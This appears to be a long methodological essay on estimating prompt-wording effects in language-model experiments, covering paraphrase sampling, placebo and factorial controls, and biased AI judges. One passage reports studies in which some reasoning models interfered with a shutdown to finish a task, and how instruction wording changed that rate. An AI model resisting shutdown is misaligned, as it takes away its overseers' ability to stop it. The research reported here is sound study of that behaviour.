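In the sneaker comparison, this test gave false positives at most 8% of the time for any model. But it needs enough wordings. Five pairs allow only 32 patterns of signs, and two of them always match the observed effect in size, so the p-value can't fall below 6.3% if the analyst lists every pattern. Eight pairs allow 256 patterns and a p-value as low as 0.8%. Helm and Priebe draw patterns at random, so their significant results with five wordings depended on which patterns happened to be drawn. Having so few patterns with five wordings helps explain why, in their data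 for one Mistral model with 50 personas, 20 wordings with five repeats detected the difference between sneakers and boots every time, while five wordings with 20 repeats detected it 49% of the time.

A wording effect does not distort a comparison if it is the same on both sides. If the two messages had used identical sentences apart from the product, a phrase that raised interest in sneakers would probably have raised interest in boots too, and most of the effect would have cancelled. Helm and Priebe's mathematical model gives both messages the same wording effects, but the failure in their data arose because the two groups contained different paraphrases. The company has the same problem, because its control prompt contains no sentence whose wording effects could cancel those of the treatment sentence.

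Flipping wordings ignores the uncertainty from the choice of dilemmas. If the instruction had no average effect over all dilemmas and wordings, the company would get a false positive about 8% of the time with eight wordings and 38% with 100, because adding wordings would shrink the other uncertainty but not the uncertainty from its 200 dilemmas. Flipping dilemmas after averaging over eight wordings would give a false positive 14% of the time. The combined standard error avoids both problems.

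### The dispute over how much wording matters

Early studies reported large effects from trivial changes. Messing cites work by Sclar and colleagues (2024) in which formatting choices alone made accuracy vary by 76 percentage points. In another case, labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science.

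Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that scoring methods contributed to the variation reported in earlier studies. Many of those studies compared the probabilities of the answer options or searched the output for an answer in an exact format, and both methods can mark a correct answer as wrong because of its form. Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six tests with 12 prompt templates. With the old scoring, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared each response with the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. On a mathematics test whose scoring rules already accepted equivalent expressions, the templates made little difference under either method.

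So a good part of the reported sensitivity was measurement error. But stable averages can hide changes on individual questions. Human raters checked 50 questions from each of the six tests, and all 12 templates led to the same verdict on 73% of them. For graduate-level science questions, it was only 52%. All six tests also had known correct answers, unlike the company's dilemmas.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models grade the same material under five wordings of the grading instructions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.89 between repeated runs with identical instructions, but averaged about 0.40 across the five wordings. Human annotators working from the same paraphrases reached 0.80. The models' grades were more stable when they checked answers against a reference or supporting evidence than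 when they rated qualities such as how interesting a dialogue was. Hua and colleagues studied the first kind of task, but assessing honesty in a dilemma looks more like the second.

The largest recent difference between wordings is in *AfriSyCo* (2026), which tests whether assertive framing leads models to endorse a suggested answer in African-language material. In 48 cases in Twi, Qwen3-8B chose the target answer 70.8% of the time under one wording and 4.2% under a paraphrase. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) scored how well models simulate people in behavioural studies. Scores differed by 1.3 to 13.3 points across three wordings with the same information, depending on the model and the study. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 scenarios about whom or what to protect first and detected no reliable shift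 in any of four models.

Running the same prompt repeatedly does not show whether its wording affects the output. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had models select genes from identical data under two similar prompts. Each prompt produced nearly the same list every time, but the two prompts' lists differed. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have responded correctly to a small difference in meaning.

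The evidence doesn't support a general figure that could replace the company's own estimate. Most of these studies also measured how wording changes a score, while the company needs to know how it changes an effect. If the company reworded the dilemmas in all its prompts, scores in both arms would shift and much of the change would cancel. Rewording the added sentence affects only the treatment arm, so that change wouldn't cancel.

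### The missing population of wordings

The standard error for the instruction treats the eight sentences as a random sample, but there is no list of every sentence that asks for consideration of others, and these eight were not chosen at random. Given the same problem, *AfriSyCo* declines to generalise to unseen prompts. Its interval for the effect of assertive framing, 20.7 to 42.0 points, allows for variation between three families of prompts, but the paper presents it as a sensitivity check.

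The objection, taken strictly, also rules out standard errors for dilemmas, since nobody has a list of all dilemmas either. DeBruine and Barr (2021) suggest that researchers think of generalising to a population of *encounters*, events in which a typical subject meets a typical stimulus. That describes what the company wants to know, but someone still has to decide what a typical wording is.

Messing uses a rule to decide which wordings belong to the population. They must give the same task, ask for the same output format and call for the same kind of reasoning, but their vocabulary and sentence structure may vary. A researcher can go further and define the population by the procedure that produces it, for example all sentences that a named model writes in response to a fixed request and that pass a fixed check. Other researchers can then draw new sentences from the same population and test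 the claim again. The interval applies to that population, and readers can judge whether it is broad enough to be interesting.

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that researchers should choose materials to rule out rival explanations rather than to represent a population. Simonsohn adds that five to ten materials can be more than enough in many situations, and that consistency between them matters more than the average. In one example, a study of when people approve of revealing a secret, approval across 20 pairs of stories was higher on average when the misdeed was intentional, but nearly half the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, where participants may have wanted to get him help. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, similarly warn that failing to sample materials can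 leave researchers unsure which concept they have tested.

Varying the wording is more useful to the company for testing whether the idea of consideration causes the effect than for trying to represent all possible sentences. If honesty rises only under the sentences that mention harm, the idea of consideration probably isn't responsible, whatever the average effect. An ordinary standard error on that average would overstate how precisely the eight sentences can be used to predict the effect of a ninth. The company can instead report the random-effects interval, state how it produced the sentences, and show the effect of each one.

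Such a display needs to show how much spread chance alone would produce. At $K = 1$, the highest and lowest of eight observed effects would typically be about 10 points apart even if all eight sentences worked equally well, and about 15 points apart with the variation assumed here. Simonsohn's plots therefore include the spread expected if every stimulus had the same effect. With eight wordings, the estimated variance between wordings would also come out at zero or below in about one study in nine, despite the assumed variation. The company shouldn't take such an estimate as proof that wording makes no difference.

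### Writing wordings and checking their meaning

The first step is to write down what every wording must have in common. In the company's case, each sentence should ask the model to consider the effects of its answer on all the people involved. "Take into account everyone your answer could affect" does this, while "Think about who your answer might hurt" covers only harm. The company can include sentences about harm alone to test a rival explanation, but it should label them as a separate group and leave them out of the average.

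*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, the paper behind Simonsohn's argument, proposes a procedure called *Mix-and-Match* that samples materials systematically from different categories. For prompts, this could mean listing features that might affect the result unintentionally, such as length, formality and whether the sentence is a command, and then writing sentences for different combinations of them. A language model asked for eight paraphrases may change only the vocabulary. Sentences from several people who haven't seen the original would add variety. The test should include the original wording, as Messing's study did.

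Paraphrasing an instruction can easily change its meaning. Helm and Priebe used one small model both to write and to approve their sneaker sentences, and the approved list includes a request for running shoes and another for "stylish sneakers". Some of the variation they attributed to wording was therefore variation in meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* used a stricter procedure. Its rewriting instructions listed the details to preserve, including the numbers and the order of the options, and prohibited new hazards or moral rules. Two judges then separately assessed whether each paraphrase had the same meaning, kept the constraints, read as natural English and differed substantially in wording. The study excluded any paraphrase that either judge rejected, without trying to repair it, and nobody looked at the tested models' answers before deciding.

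Automatic similarity scores are a weak substitute for such a check. Subasic and colleagues' grading prompts had an average similarity of 0.93 on a standard measure that compares numerical representations of sentences, well above the usual threshold of 0.80. But more similar pairs didn't produce more consistent grades (the correlation was −0.11). The researchers also asked people whether each pair of prompts required the same task, and had others carry out the task under different wordings. The company could do the same on a small scale by asking people who don't know the hypothesis to answer a few dilemmas as its sentences instruct. If people also respond differently to two sentences, the sentences probably don't mean the same thing.

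All of this has to happen before the model answers any dilemmas. If the company removes a sentence because it lowered honesty, the remaining sentences no longer represent the procedure that produced them. Picking the best-performing wording biases the estimate even more. A sentence that passed the check therefore stays in the average, even if its effect is embarrassing.

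## Control prompts and effects caused by wording

Eight wordings of the instruction could all raise honesty just because each adds a command to the system prompt, while the control prompt adds nothing. Any extra command might make the model answer more carefully. To check this, the company tests a placebo prompt that replaces the instruction with "Consider how your answer addresses the question". This sentence also has seven words and begins the same way as the instruction, but it doesn't mention the people concerned.

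Suppose the model answers the 200 dilemmas five times under each of three prompts. The share of honest answers is 70% with no added text, 76% with the placebo and 79% with the original instruction. With the paired standard error of 1.9 points, the three comparisons are:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction minus no text | 9 | 5.3 to 12.7 |
| Placebo minus no text | 6 | 2.3 to 9.7 |
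| Instruction minus placebo | 3 | −0.7 to 6.7 |

Someone who ran only a before-and-after test would have attributed the whole 9-point gain to consideration for others. The content of the instruction accounts for an estimated 3 of those points, with an interval that runs from a slight loss to most of the total gain.

The company has to calculate the difference between the instruction and the placebo directly. Researchers sometimes test each one against no text and then compare whether the two results are statistically significant, which can mislead. If the instruction had gained 5 points and the placebo 3, only the instruction's gain would be significant. But the difference between them would be 2 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 5.7. That interval includes zero, so the result wouldn't show that the instruction's content matters.

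### What each control measures

| Control prompt | What it shares with the treatment prompt | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No added text | The rest of the system prompt | Everything the added sentence does |
| Filler of equal length | Also length and position | Everything except the effect of having more text there |
| Placebo | Also format and tone | The effect of the content, minus any effect of the placebo's own content |
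| Opposite instruction | Also the topic | How much it matters which way the instruction points |

An operator choosing between the old system prompt and the new one needs only the comparison with no text. The placebo result is still useful, because if an almost arbitrary sentence produces two thirds of the gain, there may be a better sentence than either.

A scientist who wants to make a claim about consideration for others needs the placebo, and the opposite instruction is also useful. "Ignore how your answer affects everyone concerned" differs from the company's sentence by one word, so both mention other people and might make a question look like an ethics exam. If honesty were 79% under both, the mention of other people would explain the gain, regardless of what the sentence told the model to do about them.

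However, comparing only the two opposite sentences exaggerates the benefit of the company's sentence. If honesty were 64% under the opposite sentence, the gap would be 15 points. The company's sentence would contribute only 3 of those points, measured from the placebo's 76%, and the opposite sentence would contribute the other 12.

### What changes along with the content

Consideration for others is a latent treatment, so a prompt can convey it only through a sentence that also has a length, a command form and a moral tone. The sentence also has a position in the prompt and may change the format, for instance by interrupting a bulleted list. These features are visible in the text, so they are comparatively easy to match in a control prompt.

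The format of a prompt can produce an effect that looks like an effect of its content. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) tested whether a prompt can transfer one model's preferences to another. Some of their prompts listed 30 choices that the first model had made, always with the chosen option first. The second model then chose whichever option came first 62.7% of the time, compared with 49.5% under a generic prompt. Its answers became less like the first model's, but most of this drop in similarity disappeared when the researchers put the options in random order and took the examples from questions that the first model answered more consistently.

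Other differences depend on how the model interprets the text. The company's sentence may change the implied task, so that the model reads a request for an advertisement as a request for advice about the damp cellar. It may hint at the answer the prompt's writer wants, or make the conversation look like a test. A placebo controls for these effects only if it leads the model to similar inferences, and researchers can't verify this by counting words.

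Answer length needs separate treatment because the prompt can change it. If the instruction makes the answers longer, they have more room to mention the damp, and a judge that favours long answers may add to the apparent gain. Comparing only answers of equal length would be a poor correction, because it would remove part of the prompt's effect and select unusual answers under both prompts. The company could set the same length limit under every prompt, but it would then be measuring the effect under that limit.

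### Padding a prompt

Length is the easiest feature to match, but matching it with meaningless text, such as a row of dots, can improve a model's answers considerably. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, inserted dots, numbers or the alphabet between a question and the place for the answer, and had models answer without writing out any reasoning. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Kimi K2's accuracy on the equations rose from 18% to 36%.

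A language model calculates internal values at every input token, so extra tokens provide more room for computation. In DeepSeek V3, information passed from the question to the filler positions, and then to the position of the answer. Brauer and colleagues tested whether this mattered by copying the internal values at the filler positions from one problem into another. In one version, the first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the candidates for the second problem.

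The effect depends on where the filler goes and what it looks like. Filler before the question didn't help. On the Mozart type of question, scrambled sequences helped about 10 points less than dots or ordered sequences. The company's sentence comes before the dilemma, so the extra tokens probably explain none of its gain. But a reminder that comes after the question might help partly by giving the model more tokens to work with. A researcher whose control prompt has no text in that place would attribute this benefit to the reminder's meaning.

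Matching length also leaves other differences in place. *Rift* (2026) compared a measure of a small model's internal activity under honest prompts and under longer prompts that told it to lie. The measure was 0.160 for the honest prompts and 0.238 for the longer ones. Padding the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens raised their value to 0.179, so length accounted for about a quarter of the gap. *Rift* attributes the rest to deception. But the longer prompts also told the model to play a role, and padding doesn't control for that.

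Meaningful text is a better control when the treatment consists of detailed instructions. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) tested prompts that direct a model's attention to particular persuasion strategies. The control prompt was a request for a general analysis of persuasiveness, in six versions that were all longer than the average treatment prompt. If the treatment still does better, extra length can't be the reason. However, if long prompts make a model less accurate, a control that is too long will make the treatment look better than it is. Equal length is safer when the effect of length is unknown. Every prompt in this study also required a score with a brief explanation, which kept the answers about equally long.

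### What a model infers from a changed prompt

When a model plays a person, changing one stated fact can change its assumptions about facts the prompt leaves out. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* demonstrates this with 40 supermarket products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price. The researchers had GPT-4o mini fill in details the prompt left out. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and more days until the expiry date. The experiment was supposed to change only the current price, but it also changed the shopping conditions the model assumed.

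The researchers then had the model decide whether to buy. Averaged over the products, its purchases first rose with the price and then fell. Among 991 people who answered a similar survey, purchases fell as the price rose.

The paper traces this to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The product is currently priced at 5 dollars" can lead to either of two questions:

$$P(\text{buy} \mid \text{do}(\text{price}=5)) \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(\text{buy} \mid \text{price}=5)$$

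The left-hand expression is the probability of a purchase when somebody sets the price to 5 dollars and changes nothing else. The right-hand expression is the probability across all occasions when the price happens to be 5 dollars, including any accompanying differences in shops and competitors. The two probabilities generally differ, so even a perfect model can't give both correctly from the same prompt.

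Stating the missing facts in the prompt is an obvious remedy, but it can distort behaviour in a new way. When the Coca-Cola prompt specified the price of a competing product, the simulated customers bought the cola if it cost no more than the competitor and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. The researchers also increased the number of personal characteristics used to describe the simulated customers from 14 to 30. The predictions improved at first but then got worse, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to characteristics that rarely affect a purchase.

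The paper's preferred remedy is *unblinding*, which means telling the model about the experiment and its random prices. Unblinding lowered the average error in predicted purchase probabilities for every model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397.

Part of that gain may come from the role given to the model, which changes along with the information about the experiment. The original prompt tells the model that it is a customer, while the unblinded prompt tells it that it is an expert in predicting customer behaviour. A third prompt, with the expert role but no mention of randomisation, would have separated the two effects.

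The drawback of unblinding the model is that it then forecasts what a customer would do instead of acting as the customer. The company wants to measure its assistant's own behaviour, so it has to keep the model blinded and choose a control that suggests much the same setting as the treatment. The opposite instruction does this better than a sentence about addressing the question.

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether ambiguous instructions caused models' apparent resistance to shutdown. Palisade Research had built an environment in which a model works on a simple task and may learn that its machine is about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown to finish the task. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* compared several wordings of an instruction to allow the shutdown: a polite request, a version with capital letters and "YOU MUST", and a version that added that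 this took priority over every other instruction. Clearer wording lowered the rate of resistance, but didn't always eliminate it in OpenAI's reasoning models.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment. The model's resistance fell to zero when the prompt stated that complying with the shutdown took priority. The later paper *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The rate of resistance differed substantially between models and varied with the strength and clarity of the instruction. The models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

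The graded wordings are a better design than a single comparison against a prompt with no instruction. The two strongest versions differ only in the sentence about priority, so the change between them can't come from the capital letters, but it could still come from the added emphasis. An equally forceful sentence about something else, such as the format of the answer, would have controlled for that.

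### Placebo experiments

Programmers often show a model its failed program and the error, then let it try again. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) ran a preregistered experiment to test whether the information about the error helps. A model with 1.5 billion parameters made four attempts at each of 40 programming tasks under each of four kinds of prompt, producing 640 programs. The tasks were ones that small models usually failed. A task counted as solved if at least one attempt passed the public tests.

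| Information in the prompt | Tasks solved out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Errors selected by a system that learned during the run | 10 |
| Placebo with the same layout but no information about errors | 12 |
| Errors from a different task | 8 |
| The same system without learning during the run | 7 |

İşcan planned to credit the content of the real errors only if they beat both the placebo and the mismatched errors by at least five tasks. They scored two tasks below the placebo, so the study does not support the idea that error information helps these models.

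It doesn't show that the information is useless either. In each comparison, only six to eight tasks had different results under the two prompts. A 95% interval for the difference between real errors and placebo would run from roughly −18 to +8 percentage points, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. İşcan states that the study didn't test equivalence and that the prompts were not exactly equal in length. The models were also very small, and larger ones may make better use of an error message.

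İşcan's first placebo removed the programming task along with the error information, so almost any treatment would have beaten it. A pilot run exposed the mistake, and İşcan corrected it before the main experiment. Published studies rarely reveal such problems, because a bad placebo produces the result the researchers hoped for.

Researchers can use a second type of placebo, such as the errors from a different task, when the added text varies from item to item. They shuffle the texts so that each item gets one written for another item. The treatment and the placebo then contain the same texts overall, so their length, vocabulary and tone match. The company can't do this because it adds the same sentence to every dilemma.

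*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used shuffled texts to study explanations of an electricity forecast. For each of 60 weeks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 estimated which of four ranges the forecast's error fell into and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They received no explanation, an explanation of that week's forecast, or a shuffled one, which a model had written for another week.

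| Explanation | Correct estimates | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence and that its content did not, but their data are less clear. The real explanations raised confidence significantly compared with no explanation (p = 0.002), and the placebo just missed significance (p = 0.051). The difference between the real explanations and the placebo was not significant (p = 0.12), so the data don't establish that content matters, even though only the real explanations had a significant effect. But the placebo raised average confidence only about two thirds as much as the real explanations did, so content may have contributed the rest.

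The accuracy results are also inconclusive, because the experiment was too small to show either a useful benefit or the absence of one. The researchers had decided to treat odds ratios between 0.84 and 1.20 as practically no effect. For real explanations compared with none, the estimated odds ratio was 1.24, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 2.28.

A placebo also supports claims only about the outcome that researchers measured with it. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a reminder not to infer connections without evidence. In one task, models read about two groups with the same ratio of good to bad behaviour and then chose a teammate from one of them. They usually chose from the larger group because they had read more about it. Compared with no reminder, the reminder raised the share of choices from the smaller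 group from 28% to 50% in one model and from 17% to 25% in another.

Mai and colleagues also wrote a placeholder reminder of about the same length and used it as a control when measuring changes in the models' internal features. The real reminder changed the features for analytical reasoning much more than the placeholder did. This is evidence that length doesn't explain the internal changes, but the reported gains in the models' choices are still relative to no reminder. The placeholder in this task also told the model to consider both groups, which might reduce the bias by itself. If it does, comparing the real reminder with the placeholder would understate the real reminder's effect.

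### Switching parts on and off

A single placebo shows how much of the gain remains after the researcher removes the content. It can't show which of the other features produced the rest. For that, researchers use a *factorial design*, which varies several features independently and tests every combination. The company could vary whether its sentence mentions the people concerned and whether it is a command:

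| | Command | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| People concerned | "Consider how your answer affects everyone concerned." | "Your answer affects everyone concerned." |
| No people | "Consider how your answer addresses the question." | "Your answer addresses the question." |

Let $h_{pc}$ be the share of honest answers, with $p = 1$ if the sentence mentions people and $c = 1$ if it is a command. The *main effect* of mentioning people is the average of its effects in the two columns:

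$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(h_{11}-h_{01}) + (h_{10}-h_{00})\big]$$

The *interaction* is the difference between those two effects:

$$(h_{11}-h_{01}) - (h_{10}-h_{00})$$

If it is far from zero, mentioning people works differently in a command than in a statement.

The factorial design uses its data efficiently because every answer helps estimate both main effects. Two separate experiments, one on people and one on commands, would take 4,000 answers at $K = 5$ and give a standard error of 1.9 points for each effect. With the same number of answers, the factorial design lowers this to about 1.5 points if the effect on each dilemma is the same in both columns. The standard error for the interaction is larger, at least 2.2 points.

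Çelebi and Penczynski used a much larger factorial design to study *codebooks*, the written instructions that human annotators follow to classify texts. In *Much Ado about Prompting* (2026), they divided the codebooks into definitions of the categories, background on the experiment, theory and worked examples. They tested up to 32 combinations of these parts before adding examples, and tested changes to format and framing separately. They sent about 703,000 requests to four models.

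In one task, models had to judge how many steps of strategic reasoning 493 messages from a voting game showed. GPT 5.4 agreed with the human annotators on the following shares:

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 47.4% | 84.8% |
| Full codebook text | 81.3% | 84.0% |

The full text adds 33.9 points when the prompt has no examples and subtracts 0.8 points when it does. Its main effect of 16.5 points describes neither case. Examples and definitions contain much of the same information, so each helps mainly when the other is missing. Testing the full text only with examples would have made it look useless.

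Leaving out part of a codebook also shortens the prompt, so any effect could come from the missing information or the shorter length. Çelebi and Penczynski therefore tested versions with additional explanations and others with the same amount of irrelevant text. Neither addition significantly changed GPT 5.4's accuracy. Both affected the smaller models when the prompt contained no examples, but mostly had no effect when it contained examples. Format changes had almost no significant effects on any model when the prompt contained the full text.

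These tests could have missed small effects because the researchers counted a difference only if its p-value was below 0.001. If two prompts led to different verdicts on a tenth of the 493 messages, a difference of up to about 5 percentage points could have gone undetected. The tasks also have agreed answers and detailed rules for finding them. Irrelevant text may have more influence on a dilemma about a damp cellar, which leaves the model more freedom.

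Factorial designs can also remove an unwanted effect. In five such experiments on judgements of similarity, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 tended to favour options because of their order and labels. The strength of these biases depended on how the question was framed and whether the model had to justify its answer. Telling the models that the order and labels were random didn't help, so unblinding doesn't always work. Averaging over all combinations of the features removed these biases. Every option then appears equally often in each position and with each label, so a preference for a certain position or label benefits all options equally.

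Each feature with two versions doubles the number of prompts, so seven such features require 128 prompts. Researchers can test a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations if they assume that complicated interactions are small. They also need features they can vary separately, which rules out concern for others and moral tone.

### No placebo is inert

Critics of placebo prompts can point out that any text changes a model's probabilities, so no added text is neutral. The best evidence comes from Babu and colleagues, who had ten models make 110 choices between two options, such as a memorable rounded figure or the exact one for a headline. They then measured how similar each model's choices under other system prompts were to its original choices under a generic assistant prompt. A score of 1 means identical probabilities for every choice, and 0 means choosing opposite options with certainty.

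| System prompt | Average similarity to the original choices |
|---|---|
| The same generic prompt again | 0.979 |
| None | 0.960 |
| A passage about ocean currents | 0.954 |
| A passage about everyday scenes | 0.943 |
| A self-description by another model | 0.926 |
| The model's own self-description | 0.918 |

Random variation explains the gap between 0.979 and 1. The passage about ocean currents lowered the similarity by a further 0.025, although none of the choices involved the sea. However, the passages replaced the generic prompt, and removing that prompt alone lowered the similarity by 0.019, so the ocean passage itself may have had little additional effect. An empty system prompt isn't a neutral control either, since it is still a particular choice of prompt.

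The choice of placebo also affected the conclusion. The models' own descriptions shifted their choices by 0.037 more than the ocean passage did (95% interval 0.011 to 0.068), and by 0.022 more than the passage about everyday scenes did (−0.006 to 0.054). The effect of self-descriptions was therefore significant only when compared with the ocean passage.

This doesn't make placebos useless, because a placebo doesn't have to be inert. Let $F$ be the effect of the features that the company's two sentences share, $C$ the effect of the instruction's content and $P$ the effect of the placebo's own content. If the effects simply add up, the results mean that

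$$F + C = 9, \qquad F + P = 6, \qquad C - P = 3.$$

The shared part $F$ cancels in the last equation, however large it is, but $P$, the effect of the placebo's content, remains. "Consider how your answer addresses the question" might make answers more direct, and a more direct answer is more likely to mention the damp. If this raises honesty by 4 points, then $P = 4$, and the instruction's content raises honesty by 7 points instead of 3. If the placebo's content lowers honesty by 2 points, the instruction's content raises it by only 1. We can't tell which case is true by collecting more data on these two sentences.

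Testing several placebos with unrelated content can help show whether that content affects the result. One could mention the question, another the layout of the answer and a third the user's earlier messages. If the instruction beats all of them by about the same amount, the placebos' content probably matters little. If the differences vary widely, the company should report each one. As with the wordings of the instruction, the company has to write and check the placebos before it sees any results.

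A *positive control*, a prompt that should certainly work, guards against the opposite mistake. Babu and colleagues found that giving models a self-description written by another model didn't make them choose as that model had. To check that a prompt could change these choices at all, they gave three models a list of another model's actual answers, which raised the average similarity from 0.863 to 0.960. The company could use a blunt instruction to disclose every known defect or failing. If honesty stayed at 76% with that instruction, there would probably be a problem with the dilemmas or the scoring.

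Placebos need a sample of wordings for the same reason treatments do. Suppose the effects of placebo wordings also vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the company compares eight wordings of its instruction with a single placebo sentence and collects eight answers per dilemma on each side, the standard error for the effect of the content is about 4.5 points. With eight placebo sentences and the same number of answers, it is about 2.6 points. The company can reduce the error further by pairing each instruction with a similarly worded placebo. For example, it could pair "Take into account everyone your answer could affect" with "Take into account everything your answer could include". If the shared opening raises honesty, it should do so in both sentences, and most of that effect will cancel.

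## Scoring answers with human raters and AI judges

All the honesty figures so far are based on the assumption that each answer's score is correct. A person or a program produces that score, and if the scoring method works differently on the answers to two prompts, it can create an apparent effect when honesty hasn't changed.

The company has four ways to score honesty. It could ask the model to choose between two replies to the seller with the damp cellar and count how often it picks the one that mentions the damp. This needs no interpretation, but real users don't give the assistant a list of replies. A text rule, such as a search for the word "damp", works on free answers and takes little compute, but it fails on phrasings nobody expected, much as exact answer matching marks correct answers as wrong. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior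 Gap Across 25 Models*, checked several text rules against human ratings. Models that used more refusal phrases got lower human ratings for caution (the correlation was −0.42), so Contreras didn't interpret that rule's results.

Human raters can judge meaning, but they are slow and often disagree. In one of Messing's data sets, nine people judged which country each of 50 answers favoured. Their agreement was only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their combined ratings had a reliability of 0.85. The fourth option is a *judge*, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. It can score all the company's answers quickly and cheaply.

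### Errors that shrink an effect and errors that create one

A judge that scores honesty as 0 or 1 can fail an honest answer or pass a dishonest one. Let $s$ be the share of honest answers that it passes and $f$ the share of dishonest answers that it passes. If the true share of honest answers is $p$, the measured share is

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this relationship to show that raw pass rates are biased. Suppose the judge passes 95% of honest answers ($s$) and 10% of dishonest ones ($f$), whichever prompt produced them. The measured effect is then the true effect multiplied by $s - f = 0.85$, so a true effect of 5 points is measured as 4.25. The standard error stays at about 1.9 points, which makes the effect harder to detect. But if the prompt has no effect, a judge like this won't show one on average, and it can't reverse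 a true effect as long as $s$ is greater than $f$.

Now suppose that the new sentence has no effect on honesty but makes the answers longer, and that long dishonest answers fool the judge more often:

| | Control prompt | Treatment prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are honest | 70% | 70% |
| Honest answers that pass | 95% | 95% |
| Dishonest answers that pass | 10% | 25% |
| Measured share of honest answers | 69.5% | 74.0% |
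| Verdicts that are correct | 93.5% | 89% |

The company would measure a gain of 4.5 points. With a standard error of 1.9, the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 8.2 points and the p-value is about 2%. With 2,000 dilemmas, the standard error would fall to 0.6 points but the measured gain would still be 4.5, so more data would only make the company more confident in a false result. Testing other wordings wouldn't help if they also lengthened the answers.

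Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone*, derives a general formula for judge errors that depend on the condition. In the notation used here, with 1 for treatment and 0 for control, it is

$$m_1 - m_0 = (s_0 - f_0)(p_1 - p_0) + (s_1 - s_0)\,p_1 + (f_1 - f_0)(1 - p_1).$$

The first term is the shrunken true effect, and the other two are bias. In the company's case, the first two terms are zero and the last is $0.15 \times 0.3$, or 4.5 points. The bias can also hide a real gain. In Schultzberg's example, a judge recognises 90% of good answers from the old version of a product but only 87% from the new one, which turns a true improvement of 2 points into a measured loss of 0.25 points.

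AI judges respond to length in different ways. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with expanded versions that added no content. Three judges preferred the expanded versions, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. In Contreras's data, the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Some of that gap comes from noise, because the human ratings were so unreliable that their correlation with any measure could hardly have exceeded about 0.56. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four judges on six data sets. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of them, but on another, some judges were more accurate on longer texts. The company therefore has to measure its judge's bias on its own answers rather than rely on published results.

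The judge's instructions can also cause errors. Ahmad (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, kept a set of answers about videos fixed and changed only the examples shown to the judge. When most of the examples were acceptances, the pass rate rose by about 30 points on one test and 20 on another, but it did not fall by a similar amount when most were rejections. If the company revised the judge's examples after scoring the control answers, it could mistake the resulting rise in the pass rate for an effect of its sentence.

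### Why agreement with humans is not enough

Researchers usually check a judge by having people score a sample of the same answers. The company's judge would do well on this check, even though the whole measured effect is false. Over the two prompts together, 91% of its verdicts would be correct. Its *Cohen's kappa*, which adjusts agreement for chance, would be 0.79, and a common convention calls anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement.

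Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, studied this problem with simulations and built a free software package, evalstats, to correct for it. When biased judges scored on a five-point scale, false positives were most common at agreement of about 0.80 to 0.90, and their rate returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. For scores of 0 or 1, higher kappa meant fewer false positives, but the rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. With unbiased judges, the rate stayed at 5%, so high agreement isn't harmful in itself. The peak probably occurs because a judge with high agreement makes few random errors, and a small bias is easier to detect when there is little noise.

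Arawjo also shows the problem with real scores. Six language models rated 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics, and Arawjo averaged their ratings. On a sample of 30 essays per topic, these averages agreed with human raters' scores with a kappa of 0.66. A standard test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), but the human scores for all 860 essays did not differ significantly (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and underrated those about distance learning by 0.06. After a correction based on the 30 labelled essays per topic, the p-value was 0.31. Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test found a significant difference 5.0% of the time.

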